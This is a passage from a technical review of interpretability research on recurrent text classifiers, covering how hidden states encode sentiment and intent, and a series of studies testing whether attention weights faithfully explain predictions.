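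Yelp reviews led to a line in the earlier sentiment networks, where the labels were positive and negative, and to a plane when the labels were stars. So the labels helped determine what the network kept from much the same kind of text. Aitken and colleagues could also predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurred in each class, without looking at the network.

The networks were trained with weight decay. A strong penalty could reduce the number of dimensions in their representations, and a weak one could increase it. This fits the form of the loss, since cross-entropy alone is the same for two equally predictive representations, even if one is smaller.

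### How "not" changes "good"

A plain running total would count "not good" as praise. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much the networks relied on word order by shuffling the words in the Yelp test reviews. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model, so the GRU must have used some information about order.

They found the mechanism in their toy language, which also had a word like "extremely" that doubled the valence of the next word and a word like "not" that reversed the valence of the next four. Valence words moved the state along the line, but these modifiers pushed it sideways, off the line. There, the network responds differently to its input, so after "not", the word "good" lowers the total by 1 instead of raising it. The state then returns to the line.

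To find modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the GRU's response to the next word. Most changed it very little. The exceptions included "not", "never" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero", as in "zero stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the sideways shifts, and negating and intensifying words occupied different parts of the plane they define. The shifts decayed quickly, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the two directions.

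Removing the main modifier directions from the state at every step lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect. This is causal evidence that the network uses the sideways shifts.

The GRU also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state acted much like the word "extremely" and amplified the opening words. Each valence word's initial effect was larger than its lasting one, and the review ended before the effect of the last words could shrink. Both effects were small. Removing the first added 68 errors on the test reviews, and removing the second added 20.

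These findings were specific enough to build into a simpler classifier. On Yelp, a bag-of-words model scored 93.57% and the GRU scored 95.84%. Adding temporary modifiers and separate adjustments for the start and end of a review raised the bag-of-words score to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap.

The state at "good" in "not good" is a clear case of lateral leakage, because "not" determines which way "good" pushes the total. The state at "not" also differs from a state on the line with the same total, so "not" leaves more of a trace at its own position than "the" does. However, the network mainly keeps the effect of "not" on the words that follow, and "never" has a similar effect.

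### Requests to a voice assistant

Classifiers don't always form a simplex. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a collection of 14,484 requests with seven almost equally common intents. "Play twenties on Groove Shark", for example, is a request to play music. A simplex for seven intents has six dimensions, but in many of the networks fewer were enough to capture 95% of the variance, with no loss of accuracy.

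Fewer than N − 1 dimensions can be enough to separate N classes. For example, seven clusters spaced around a circle occupy only two dimensions, and a linear output layer can separate them by pointing one weight vector at each. The networks had no weight decay or dropout, so explicit regularisation isn't necessary for a low-dimensional result. But their hidden states had only about 10 to 20 dimensions, compared with 256 in Aitken and colleagues' GRUs, so there was far less room for a high-dimensional result.

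The fixed points were different too. One GRU with 16 numbers in its hidden state had just three stable points, plus four saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. A network like this can't hold an arbitrary total indefinitely, because without further input its state drifts towards one of a few points. It doesn't need long storage, perhaps because the requests are short. The last hidden states nevertheless formed seven compact clusters, each lying almost exactly in the direction of one of the output layer's weight vectors.

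States from all positions also tended to group by the intent of the whole request, though less tightly than the final states. This doesn't show that the states no longer stored the words. A first word such as "play" or "rate" nearly determines the intent, so grouping by intent is partly grouping by word.

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, extended the analysis to ATIS, a collection of airline enquiries in which almost 74% of the examples have the same intent, asking about flights. A GRU tested on 16 intents reached 93.7% accuracy, and nine dimensions contained 95% of the variance. The GRU did badly on rare intents, but in different ways. Enquiries about meals, with only six training examples, had no cluster of their own, and the GRU recognised none of the six in the test set. Enquiries about flight numbers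 formed a distinct cluster, but the output weights pointed in a rather different direction, and the GRU recognised only two of eight.

The flight-number errors look like the output layer failing to use information that the state still held, while the meal errors look more like the state losing label information. There are too few test examples to measure how common each failure is, but they do show that a classifier can fail to keep even information that its training objective rewards, if the reward is rare enough.

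### What directions of small variance can hide

None of these studies trained a decoder to recover the current word, and a high share of variance doesn't show whether one would succeed. Suppose the hidden state in the nine-word example has two numbers, the running total and a code for the current word. The code is 0.01 for "the", 0.02 for "cast", and so on up to 0.07 for "awful". The total then accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, and a plot of the states would look like a line. Yet a decoder could identify every word from the code alone.

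The modifier directions show that a direction can be important even when the network's states vary little along it. They lay outside the two main directions of the Yelp GRU's states, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only by looking for changes in how the network processed its next input. Other information could occupy similar low-variance directions without affecting the label.

We might expect the state at a word's own position to hold some information about the word, because the fast decay, like the forget gate, erases the word only from *later* states, and this state has spare capacity. But when trained on real texts, Aitken and colleagues' networks learned their embeddings along with everything else. If training gave "plot" and "cast" nearly the same embedding, the difference would already be hard to read before the embeddings reached the recurrent layer.

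The networks in these studies also differ from the ones Tutek and Šnajder wanted to explain. The studied networks read text in one direction and took the label from the last hidden state, so the hidden state had to retain evidence from early words until the end. A classifier with attention can collect evidence directly from every position, and its weighted average can do some of the adding, so a running total in the hidden states may be less necessary. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left networks with attention to future work, and they predicted that the right-to-left half of a bidirectional network would contain modifiers that act on the words before them.

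## Tests of attention weights as explanations

Attention weights apply to hidden states, so treating a large weight on "superb" as a sign that the word mattered requires two assumptions. The first is that states with large weights influence the output more than states with small ones. The second is that each state's influence comes from the word at its position. This can fail, for instance, in a network that accumulates evidence as it processes the text, because most of a state's influence may come from earlier words.

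Four studies from 2019 tested this reading, mostly on recurrent text classifiers. Their results conflict much less than their conclusions.

### Attention weights and word importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked whether the words with the largest attention weights were also the most important by two other measures. One was the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the model is run again without the word.

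They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. They also tested an encoder that transforms each embedding separately, so its hidden states contain no context. The figures below are for one of the two classes in each dataset, and those for the other class differ by less than 0.1.

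| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Encoder without context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anaemia discharge notes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The gradient measure itself accounts for some of the difference between the encoders. In the encoder without context, a change in a word can reach the output only through that word's own state, so the gradient contains the word's attention weight as a factor. In the LSTM, the change also reaches the output through the states at other positions. But the encoder without context also did better on leave-one-out, by about 0.375 on average, and leave-one-out doesn't hold the attention weights fixed as the gradient measure does. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem comes from computing attention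 on states that any word in the text can influence, then displaying the weights next to the original words.

Low correlations could also come from noise, because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is meaningless. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness of τ, but argue that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two generally correlated much better with each other than either did with attention.

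### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a very large weight.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to that maximum.

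In one negative film review, the model put its largest attention weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The adversarial weights shifted attention to other words, mainly "was", but the probability stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

The main exception was detecting diabetes from discharge notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

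### Why shuffling can be harmless

The output layer of these classifiers is linear, which makes the effect of shuffling easy to calculate. If w is the output layer's weight vector and b its constant, the logit is w·(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …) + b. The attention weights sum to 1, so, as Tutek and Šnajder point out, this can be rewritten as

logit = α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂ + …, where ℓₜ = w·hₜ + b

Here ℓₜ is the logit the classifier would produce if all the attention were on position t. The actual logit is a weighted average of these per-position logits, so it lies between the smallest and the largest.

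| Per-position logits | Attention weights | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.07 | 0.888 |
| 0.1, 0.0, 4.0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
| 0.1, 0.0, 4.0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

In the upper two rows, every position gives nearly the same answer, so changing the weights hardly affects the output. The two sets of weights have a JSD of 0.31, but the probability changes by only 0.007, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit. In the lower two rows, only one position provides evidence, so taking weight away from it lowers the probability considerably.

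Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary LSTM classifiers often resemble the upper rows. In one sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, most positions on their own gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. On business and world news, the average per-position probability for correctly classified texts was 0.887, where neutral positions would give 0.5. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) by only 3.9 points. On the anaemia notes, the average was 0.568 and shuffling lowered F1 by 22.4 points. The baseball and hockey posts fit this pattern less well, with a high average of 0.811 but a drop of 14.1 points.

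Shuffling attention weights can leave the prediction nearly unchanged for other reasons too. Per-position logits of 6 and 9 both correspond to probabilities above 0.997, so moving weight between those positions barely affects the predicted probability. A text may also contain several decisive words, so that weight can move from "waste" to "awful" without changing the result. In that case, the original and new weights both fall on words that support the decision.

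An adversary also has many ways to change the attention weights without changing the output. A binary classifier's output depends on a single logit, while a film review may have 179 weights. Keeping the logit constant and the sum of the weights at 1 leaves 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for transformer attention heads. If a text has at least two more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. The same reasoning applies to Tutek and Šnajder's LSTM classifier, whose summary vector s has 300 numbers. For any note of more than 301 words, other weights give exactly the same s, and therefore the same output from every later layer. Neither result establishes how far these alternatives are from the original weights.

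The existence of alternative weights is therefore weak evidence against an attention map. Which words receive the new weight matters more. If nearly all of it were on "was", the per-position logit there would have to be about −4.6 to give a probability of 0.01. The word "was" doesn't indicate a bad film, so a logit that low would have to come from the surrounding words.

### Removing the most attended states

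Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether large attention weights identify influential states, but not whether those states represent the words at their positions. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

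One set of models applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. In another 8% to 12%, removing the most attended sentence changed the label and removing the random one didn't.

A text may repeat its evidence in several places, so Serrano and Smith also removed states one after another, from the largest attention weight down, until the label changed. If attention ranks states well, this should take few removals. They then compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models whose states contained context, cases where the gradient order needed fewer removals were at least 1.6 times as common as cases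 where the attention order needed fewer.

In models with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the label often changed only after a very large share of the states were removed. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports the same for a plain LSTM classifier, although in question answering the answer changed after few removals. The weighted-average formula explains both results. Removing a state leaves an average of the others, so the label stays the same as long as the remaining per-position logits favour it.

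Serrano and Smith then varied how much context each state could contain. A word's state could depend on the whole text with a recurrent encoder, only on the two words on either side with a convolutional encoder, and on no other words without an encoder. The less context the states contained, the fewer removals it took to change the label. Without an encoder, the attention ranking was generally at least as good as the gradient ranking. These simpler models were only a few points less accurate, with 72.3% on the topic questions compared with 75.5% for the recurrent version.

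This comparison is the clearest experimental evidence that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a label over many positions. It is imperfect because random removals also changed the label sooner in the models without an encoder, which suggests their decisions were more fragile in general. Attention combined with the gradient often ranked positions better than attention alone, so context isn't the only reason attention is an imperfect ranking.

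### Tasks that depend on attention

Most of these results are for classifiers that read a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compares such classifiers with models that read two texts, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) or to answer a question about a news article. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all attention weights were kept equal in both training and testing, and when the learned weights were shuffled at test time.

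| Task | Accuracy with learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 83.4% | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7% | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4% | −30.8 | −54.8 |

Translation behaved like the paired tasks. On one English–German dataset, shuffling lowered a translation score of 31.3 by 29.7 points.

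A single-text classifier can thus learn to do almost as well without attention, but shuffling the attention weights of a classifier trained with them can lower its score substantially, as it did on Yelp, where the drop was 7.8 points.

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate, because each score depends on the text alone. They conclude that the weights in such models don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This doesn't follow, since a gate can still let through the evidence that decides the label. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, the models without an encoder had the same kind of gate, and their weights ranked the words fairly well.

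Another, simpler explanation for the large drops on paired texts is that equal weights remove all information about the second sentence in the basic sentence-pair model. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects that sum only through the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This drop shows that the model needs attention, but not that the words with large weights are the ones that mattered.

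Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest attention weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, people judged them relevant in 84% of the original maps and 12% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling the weights only reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84%, whereas on a simple question-answering task it reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original IMDB maps were therefore mostly plausible explanations, but there is little reason to call them faithful, because the classifier did nearly as well when the weights were shuffled.

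### Can training reach the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but object to the adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, using parameters learned jointly with the other layers. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that a single model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

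"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. With equal weights, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. The paper dropped both datasets because changing weights a model doesn't need can't show much about explanation. It then retrained the models with eight random seeds to measure how much attention weights normally vary. The weights on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank were surprisingly stable, but those on notes from patients without diabetes varied so much that very different adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

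To test whether one model could produce adversarial weights for a whole dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new LSTM to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. The method succeeded on all four remaining datasets. The new models had F1 scores about as high as the originals, and their attention weights differed from the original ones by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51.

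An LSTM can learn to use such weights, although the ordinary training objective doesn't favour them. On IMDB, a stronger training signal towards different weights gave an average JSD of 0.615, not far below the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. These figures don't support Tutek and Šnajder's summary of the result, which is that training seldom reaches such weights even with a signal designed to produce them. The trained adversaries were, however, less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had built separately for each text, and the diabetes model lost accuracy when its weights moved that far. Learning such weights may also be harder in other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method didn't produce different weights on question answering and sentence-pair tasks.

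In their most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTMs' attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. The weights should help this classifier if they emphasise words that predict the label on their own. The last row of the table shows the adversarial LSTM's own F1 score at the same training setting.

| Weights used by the word-by-word classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDB |
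|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by that classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *Adversarial LSTM itself* | *0.690* | *0.938* | *0.815* | *0.905* |

The original LSTM's weights were the best guide on three datasets and nearly tied for best on the fourth. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns real information about which words predict the label, and that an adversary can't easily reproduce this information.

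The adversarial rows also point to a problem for attention maps. On IMDB, the adversarial weights emphasised words so uninformative that the word-by-word classifier did worse with these weights than with equal ones. The adversarial LSTM used the same weights and lost no accuracy, so its hidden states at those words must have contained evidence from other words. This shows that an LSTM can move evidence between words when training encourages it, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary LSTM does so.

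Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights in LSTM classifiers match other measures of word importance poorly, and that very different weights can often give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights nevertheless tend to be higher on informative words. Both findings can be true because a word can predict the label well even if the evidence contributed by a particular hidden state came from elsewhere in the input.

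### Changed coordinates, lost identity and added context

The "discrepancy" between input and hidden vectors that Tutek and Šnajder blame could mean three things, with very different consequences for an attention map.

A hidden state may have *changed coordinates*, as in the earlier rotation example. This does not harm the map, because the output layer learns to use the new coordinates.

A state may have *lost the word's identity*. Suppose the state at "superb" contains only the number +2, and "excellent" would give the same number. No decoder could recover from the state which of the two words was there. But a reader of the attention map can still see the word in the text, and if the +2 came from that word alone, the map would correctly show where the evidence came from.

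Finally, a state may have *added context*, which Tutek and Šnajder call lateral leakage. A large attention weight on such a state can mislead even if the state identifies its own word perfectly. Keeping the word's identity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful attention map. Their claim about retention concerns lost identity, not added context, and an experiment could find either without the other.

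Brunner and colleagues tested whether hidden states in BERT, which was trained mainly by masked language modelling, could still be matched to their input tokens. They ran 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens, through the model and tried to match each hidden state to the right input vector from the same example. Choosing the nearest input vector worked well up to about the fourth of twelve layers, then became steadily less accurate. Applying a learned linear map to the hidden states first let them identify 93% of tokens even in the last layer, so most of the apparent loss was a change of coordinates.

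To measure added context, they calculated how strongly each hidden state responded to small changes in each input token, then divided the response to its own token by the total for all tokens. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last, still well above the 1.7% expected if 58 tokens counted equally. But in the last two layers, 30% of hidden states responded more to some other token than to their own.

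Only 7% of tokens in the last layer could not be identified from their hidden states. So at least 23% of tokens could be identified even though their hidden states responded more strongly to another token, which shows that a hidden state can preserve its token's identity despite heavy mixing.

The identification test was fairly easy because it required choosing among a few dozen tokens rather than a whole vocabulary, and the input vectors contained information about position. A gradient measures how a state responds to small changes, not exactly how much of its content came from each word. BERT was also trained on a word-level objective, unlike a classifier trained only on labels. Still, the result shows why high mutual information between words and their hidden states isn't enough to establish that an attention map is faithful.

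### Tracing the decision back to the input

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone should use attention weights as explanations. They argue that if the aim is to show a developer which input words mattered, input attribution methods make more sense. These methods score each word by following the whole computation from input to output, and they don't require a hidden state to resemble its word.

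Suppose a network reads "superb film", where "superb" contributes 2 and "film" contributes 0, and each hidden state is the running total. Both states are then 2. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the logit is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2. An attention map gives "film" 80% of the credit, even though the state at "film" gets its entire value from "superb".

Occlusion replaces a word's input with zero and measures how the output changes. Replacing "superb" lowers the logit from 2 to 0, while replacing "film" changes nothing, so occlusion attributes the whole logit to "superb". Another method, gradient × input, multiplies each word's input by the rate at which the output changes with it. If the attention weights stay fixed, "superb" affects the logit through both states, so its score is (0.2 + 0.8) × 2 = 2. The score for "film" is 0.8 × 0 = 0. Both methods give the right answer because they include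 the effect of "superb" through both states.

The objection is right that a classifier's decisions can be explained even if its hidden states don't stay close to their words. They need to stay close only for explanations that treat each hidden state as a stand-in for its word. Attribution also takes little computation, since gradient methods need little more than one backward pass through the network.

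*The elephant in the interpretability room* is a position paper without experiments, and a method that takes the whole computation into account can still give an unfaithful explanation. Occlusion removes words, which gives the network an input unlike its training texts, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. If either "superb" or "brilliant" would be enough for a positive label, deleting one of them may change nothing, so both would appear unimportant. Gradients can be close to zero when a network is very confident. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, but the result depends on which blank input is chosen.

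A single score per word also can't describe how words work together. Suppose "good" contributes +1 to a classifier's output, "not good" contributes −1, and "not" alone contributes 0. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the output by 2, and deleting "good" raises it by 1, so occlusion scores them −2 and −1. "Good" then looks like a negative word, and the scores don't show that "not" reversed it. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that input scores alone can hardly explain a deep network fully, and that other methods are better for finding where a network stores information between input and output. For that purpose, the contents of the hidden states still matter.

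## Experiments that force hidden states to stay close to their inputs

The tests in the previous section mostly examined classifiers after ordinary training, but Tutek and Šnajder changed the training. If attention weights mislead because nothing forces a hidden state to retain information about its input word, then forcing it to do so should make the weights more trustworthy. Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways of doing this in an LSTM classifier, with quite different effects.

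### Four changes to one classifier

Tutek and Šnajder started from Jain and Wallace's single-layer LSTM classifier, with either additive or dot-product attention. They enlarged its hidden state to 300 dimensions, the same size as an embedding, so that they could measure the distance between the two.

The experiments used six datasets with two labels each: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB film reviews, AG News articles on world affairs or business, newsgroup posts on baseball or hockey, and two sets of hospital discharge notes, one for diabetes and one for anaemia. Most of the results exclude the diabetes notes, because every change to the attention weights on that dataset reduced the F1 score to zero.

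In the table, LSTM(eₜ) is shorthand for the LSTM's output at position t, which also depends on the other words.

| Variant | Hidden state | Addition to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | hₜ = LSTM(eₜ) | None |
| Concatenation | hₜ = [LSTM(eₜ); eₜ] | None |
| Residual connection | hₜ = eₜ + LSTM(eₜ) | None |
| Tying | hₜ = LSTM(eₜ) | (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² |
| Masked language modelling | hₜ = LSTM(eₜ) | η × loss on the masked words |

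Concatenation appends the word embedding to the LSTM's output, and the residual connection adds the two together. Neither changes the loss. Tutek and Šnajder treat both as baselines because they give the attention layer direct access to the word.

Tying does not change the architecture. It adds a penalty to the loss equal to δ times the squared distance between each word's hidden state and its embedding, averaged over the words in the input. The experiments use values of δ between 1 and 30. With δ at 10, an average squared distance of 0.1 adds 1 to the loss. A classifier that guesses evenly between two labels has a loss of only 0.69 nats, so the penalty can easily outweigh the classification loss.

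The last variant runs the same LSTM a second time over an altered copy of each text, with 15% of the words selected for prediction. The probability of each candidate word v depends on the dot product of the hidden state with that word's embedding, ĥₜ·e_v. The embeddings stay fixed during training because otherwise the network might learn a solution that didn't require keeping the words.

With the default starting values, the weights of dot-product attention always became uniform during training, so Tutek and Šnajder also drew larger starting values from a standard normal distribution.

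### Results on single-layer networks

The results below are for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with additive attention. The F1 scores are averages over five runs, and the two "loss" columns show how many points F1 falls when the trained attention weights are made equal or shuffled. The last column is the average per-position probability for correctly classified texts, as in the previous section, where 0.5 is neutral.

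| Variant | F1 | Mutual information | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled weights | Per-position probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84.2 | 2.32 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.712 |
| Concatenation | 83.7 | – | 1.9 | 4.7 | – |
| Residual connection | – | 5.06 | – | – | 0.685 |
| Tying | 83.5 | 4.87 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 0.586 |
| Masked language modelling | 82.8 | 3.66 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.630 |

The two baselines have gaps because Tutek and Šnajder reported attention changes only for concatenation and mutual information only for the residual connection. They describe the two baselines as consistently comparable in the attention tests.

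Tying hidden states to their input embeddings more than doubled the mutual information between words and hidden states, made the classifier more than three times as sensitive to shuffling, and lowered F1 by 0.7 points. Shuffling also hurt the tied model more than the base model on all five datasets, with both kinds of attention. Tying changed F1 by anywhere from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.7. An LSTM can therefore classify nearly as well when its hidden states have to stay near its input embeddings.

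Masked language modelling had less consistent effects. With additive attention, it increased the damage from shuffling on every dataset. With dot-product attention, it slightly reduced the damage on the Treebank, from 6.5 points to 5.4, and on IMDB, from 22.9 to 18.5.

In example sentences from the Treebank, the tied model's states at neutral words stayed close to the decision boundary and only a few positions gave a confident answer, unlike in the base model. When the base model was unsure about a sentence, the variants looked much alike, which led Tutek and Šnajder to suspect that lateral leakage happens only in confident predictions. Every variant wrongly labeled another sentence negative, apparently because of the single word "difficult".

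### More information without less leakage

The variant with the most mutual information usually isn't the most readable, so keeping the word doesn't seem to be what makes attention readable. Each cell below gives mutual information, then the per-position probability, for additive attention.

| Texts | Base | Residual | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 2.32 / 0.712 | 5.06 / 0.685 | 4.87 / 0.586 | 3.66 / 0.630 |
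| AG News | 1.94 / 0.887 | 5.47 / 0.822 | 4.08 / 0.615 | 3.85 / 0.695 |
| Baseball or hockey | 1.57 / 0.811 | 4.35 / 0.551 | 3.99 / 0.577 | 3.68 / 0.514 |
| IMDB | 2.46 / 0.625 | 5.00 / 0.609 | 5.19 / 0.533 | 3.73 / 0.562 |
| Anaemia | 3.71 / 0.568 | 5.25 / 0.547 | 4.24 / 0.531 | 4.02 / 0.515 |

On AG News, the residual connection raised mutual information by 3.53 and lowered the per-position probability by only 0.065. Tying raised mutual information by 2.14 and lowered the probability by 0.272. The residual model's states therefore contained more information about their words than the tied model's, but nearly every position still produced a confident prediction for the whole article.

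The masked model, by contrast, had the least mutual information of the three modified models on every dataset, but the lowest per-position probability on the newsgroup posts and the anaemia notes. Shuffling also reduced its F1 the most on those two datasets, by 66.0 and 37.7 points, compared with 43.2 and 27.6 for tying.

Tying gave a lower, and so better, per-position probability than the residual connection in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and attention. The exception was on the newsgroup posts, where the residual connection gave 0.551 and tying gave 0.577. But with dot-product attention on the same posts, tying lowered the probability from the base model's 0.687 to 0.516, while the residual connection raised it to 0.755.

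A little algebra accounts for the difference between the two. Write every hidden state as its word's embedding plus a remainder, hₜ = eₜ + dₜ. The logit that position t would produce on its own is then

ℓₜ = w·eₜ + w·dₜ + b

The first term depends only on the word at that position, so evidence from other words can enter only through dₜ. In the residual model, dₜ is the LSTM's output, and the loss doesn't restrict it. In the tied model, the penalty is the average of ‖dₜ‖², so it applies directly to the term that carries this leakage.

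Suppose that in the earlier example, "superb film", the embedding of "film" is (0, 1), the output weights are (1, 0), b = 0, and the LSTM at "film" has picked up (2, 0) from "superb". With a residual connection, the hidden state is (2, 1). A decoder can read "film" from the second number, so no information about the word is missing, but the logit is 2 and the position on its own gives a probability of 0.88 for "positive". Tying penalizes the squared distance between the hidden state and the embedding, which is 4 here, so training pushes the state back towards (0, 1) and the probability towards 0.5. The hidden state can have the same mutual information with "film" in both cases.

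Tying still allows some leakage. A remainder of (0.1, 0) adds only 0.01 to the penalty before weighting, but an output weight of 20 in that direction would turn it into a logit of 2. This works best in directions where the embeddings hardly vary, because large output weights there don't amplify the words' own contributions. The low per-position probabilities suggest that the trained networks didn't do this much.

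This comparison favours the view that attention becomes more readable when a word's hidden state excludes evidence from other words, and that preserving the word's own identity matters less. It fits the earlier finding that encoders without context have more informative attention weights. But the problem seems to be neighbouring words' evidence about the label, rather than context in general. Masked language modelling trains the LSTM to draw on neighbouring words, yet it still reduced the per-position probability on all five datasets.

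### What a higher mutual information score shows

If a network satisfied the tying penalty perfectly, hₜ would equal eₜ at every position, and each word could be recovered from its hidden state without error. A rise in mutual information after tying therefore mainly confirms that the penalty worked. The small drop in F1 is more informative, because the penalty did not guarantee that the drop would be small.

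Tutek and Šnajder write that the base model was "filtering or overwriting" a large amount of input information, but they compared only trained networks. As with Zhang and Bowman's probes, an untrained network is needed for comparison to tell whether the base model's low scores mean that label-only training discards words.

Tutek and Šnajder don't give a unit for their scores, which makes them hard to interpret. They used Voita and colleagues' clustering estimate with 1,000 words and 1,000 clusters, so the highest possible score is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. The practical maximum is lower because some words are far more common than others. If each word's frequency were proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 1,000 most common words would have an entropy of 5.2 nats, or 7.5 bits. Residual scores of 4.3 to 5.5 would then be close to the maximum if they are in nats, but only about 60% to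 70% of it if they are in bits.

Tutek and Šnajder regard the residual score as close to the best a model can realistically get. On IMDB, however, the tied model scored higher, at 5.19 against 5.00, and did so again on a second sample of words that was less dominated by the most common ones. The residual score is therefore only a rough upper limit, and small differences between the variants mean little. On AG News, the residual connection scored higher than tying in both samples, but its lead shrank from 1.39 to 0.34 in the second.

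Tutek's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, presents the later work in more detail and explains that the method clusters embeddings and hidden states separately. Mutual information depends only on whether one cluster label predicts the other, so the estimate can't rise just because a word's embedding and hidden state land in the same cluster, as a diagram in the thesis suggests it does. The score measures how well clusters identify words, not how close the vectors are. For example, if "film" always has an embedding in cluster 7 and a hidden state in cluster 12, the mutual information is as high as it can be even though the labels never match.

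### Sensitivity is not faithfulness

Tutek and Šnajder interpret fragility, meaning a large drop in F1 when the attention weights change, as a sign that fewer alternative explanations are available to the model. This interpretation is reasonable but limited. If shuffling the weights changes nothing, a reader can't learn much about the decision from them, but a fragile model can still have misleading weights.

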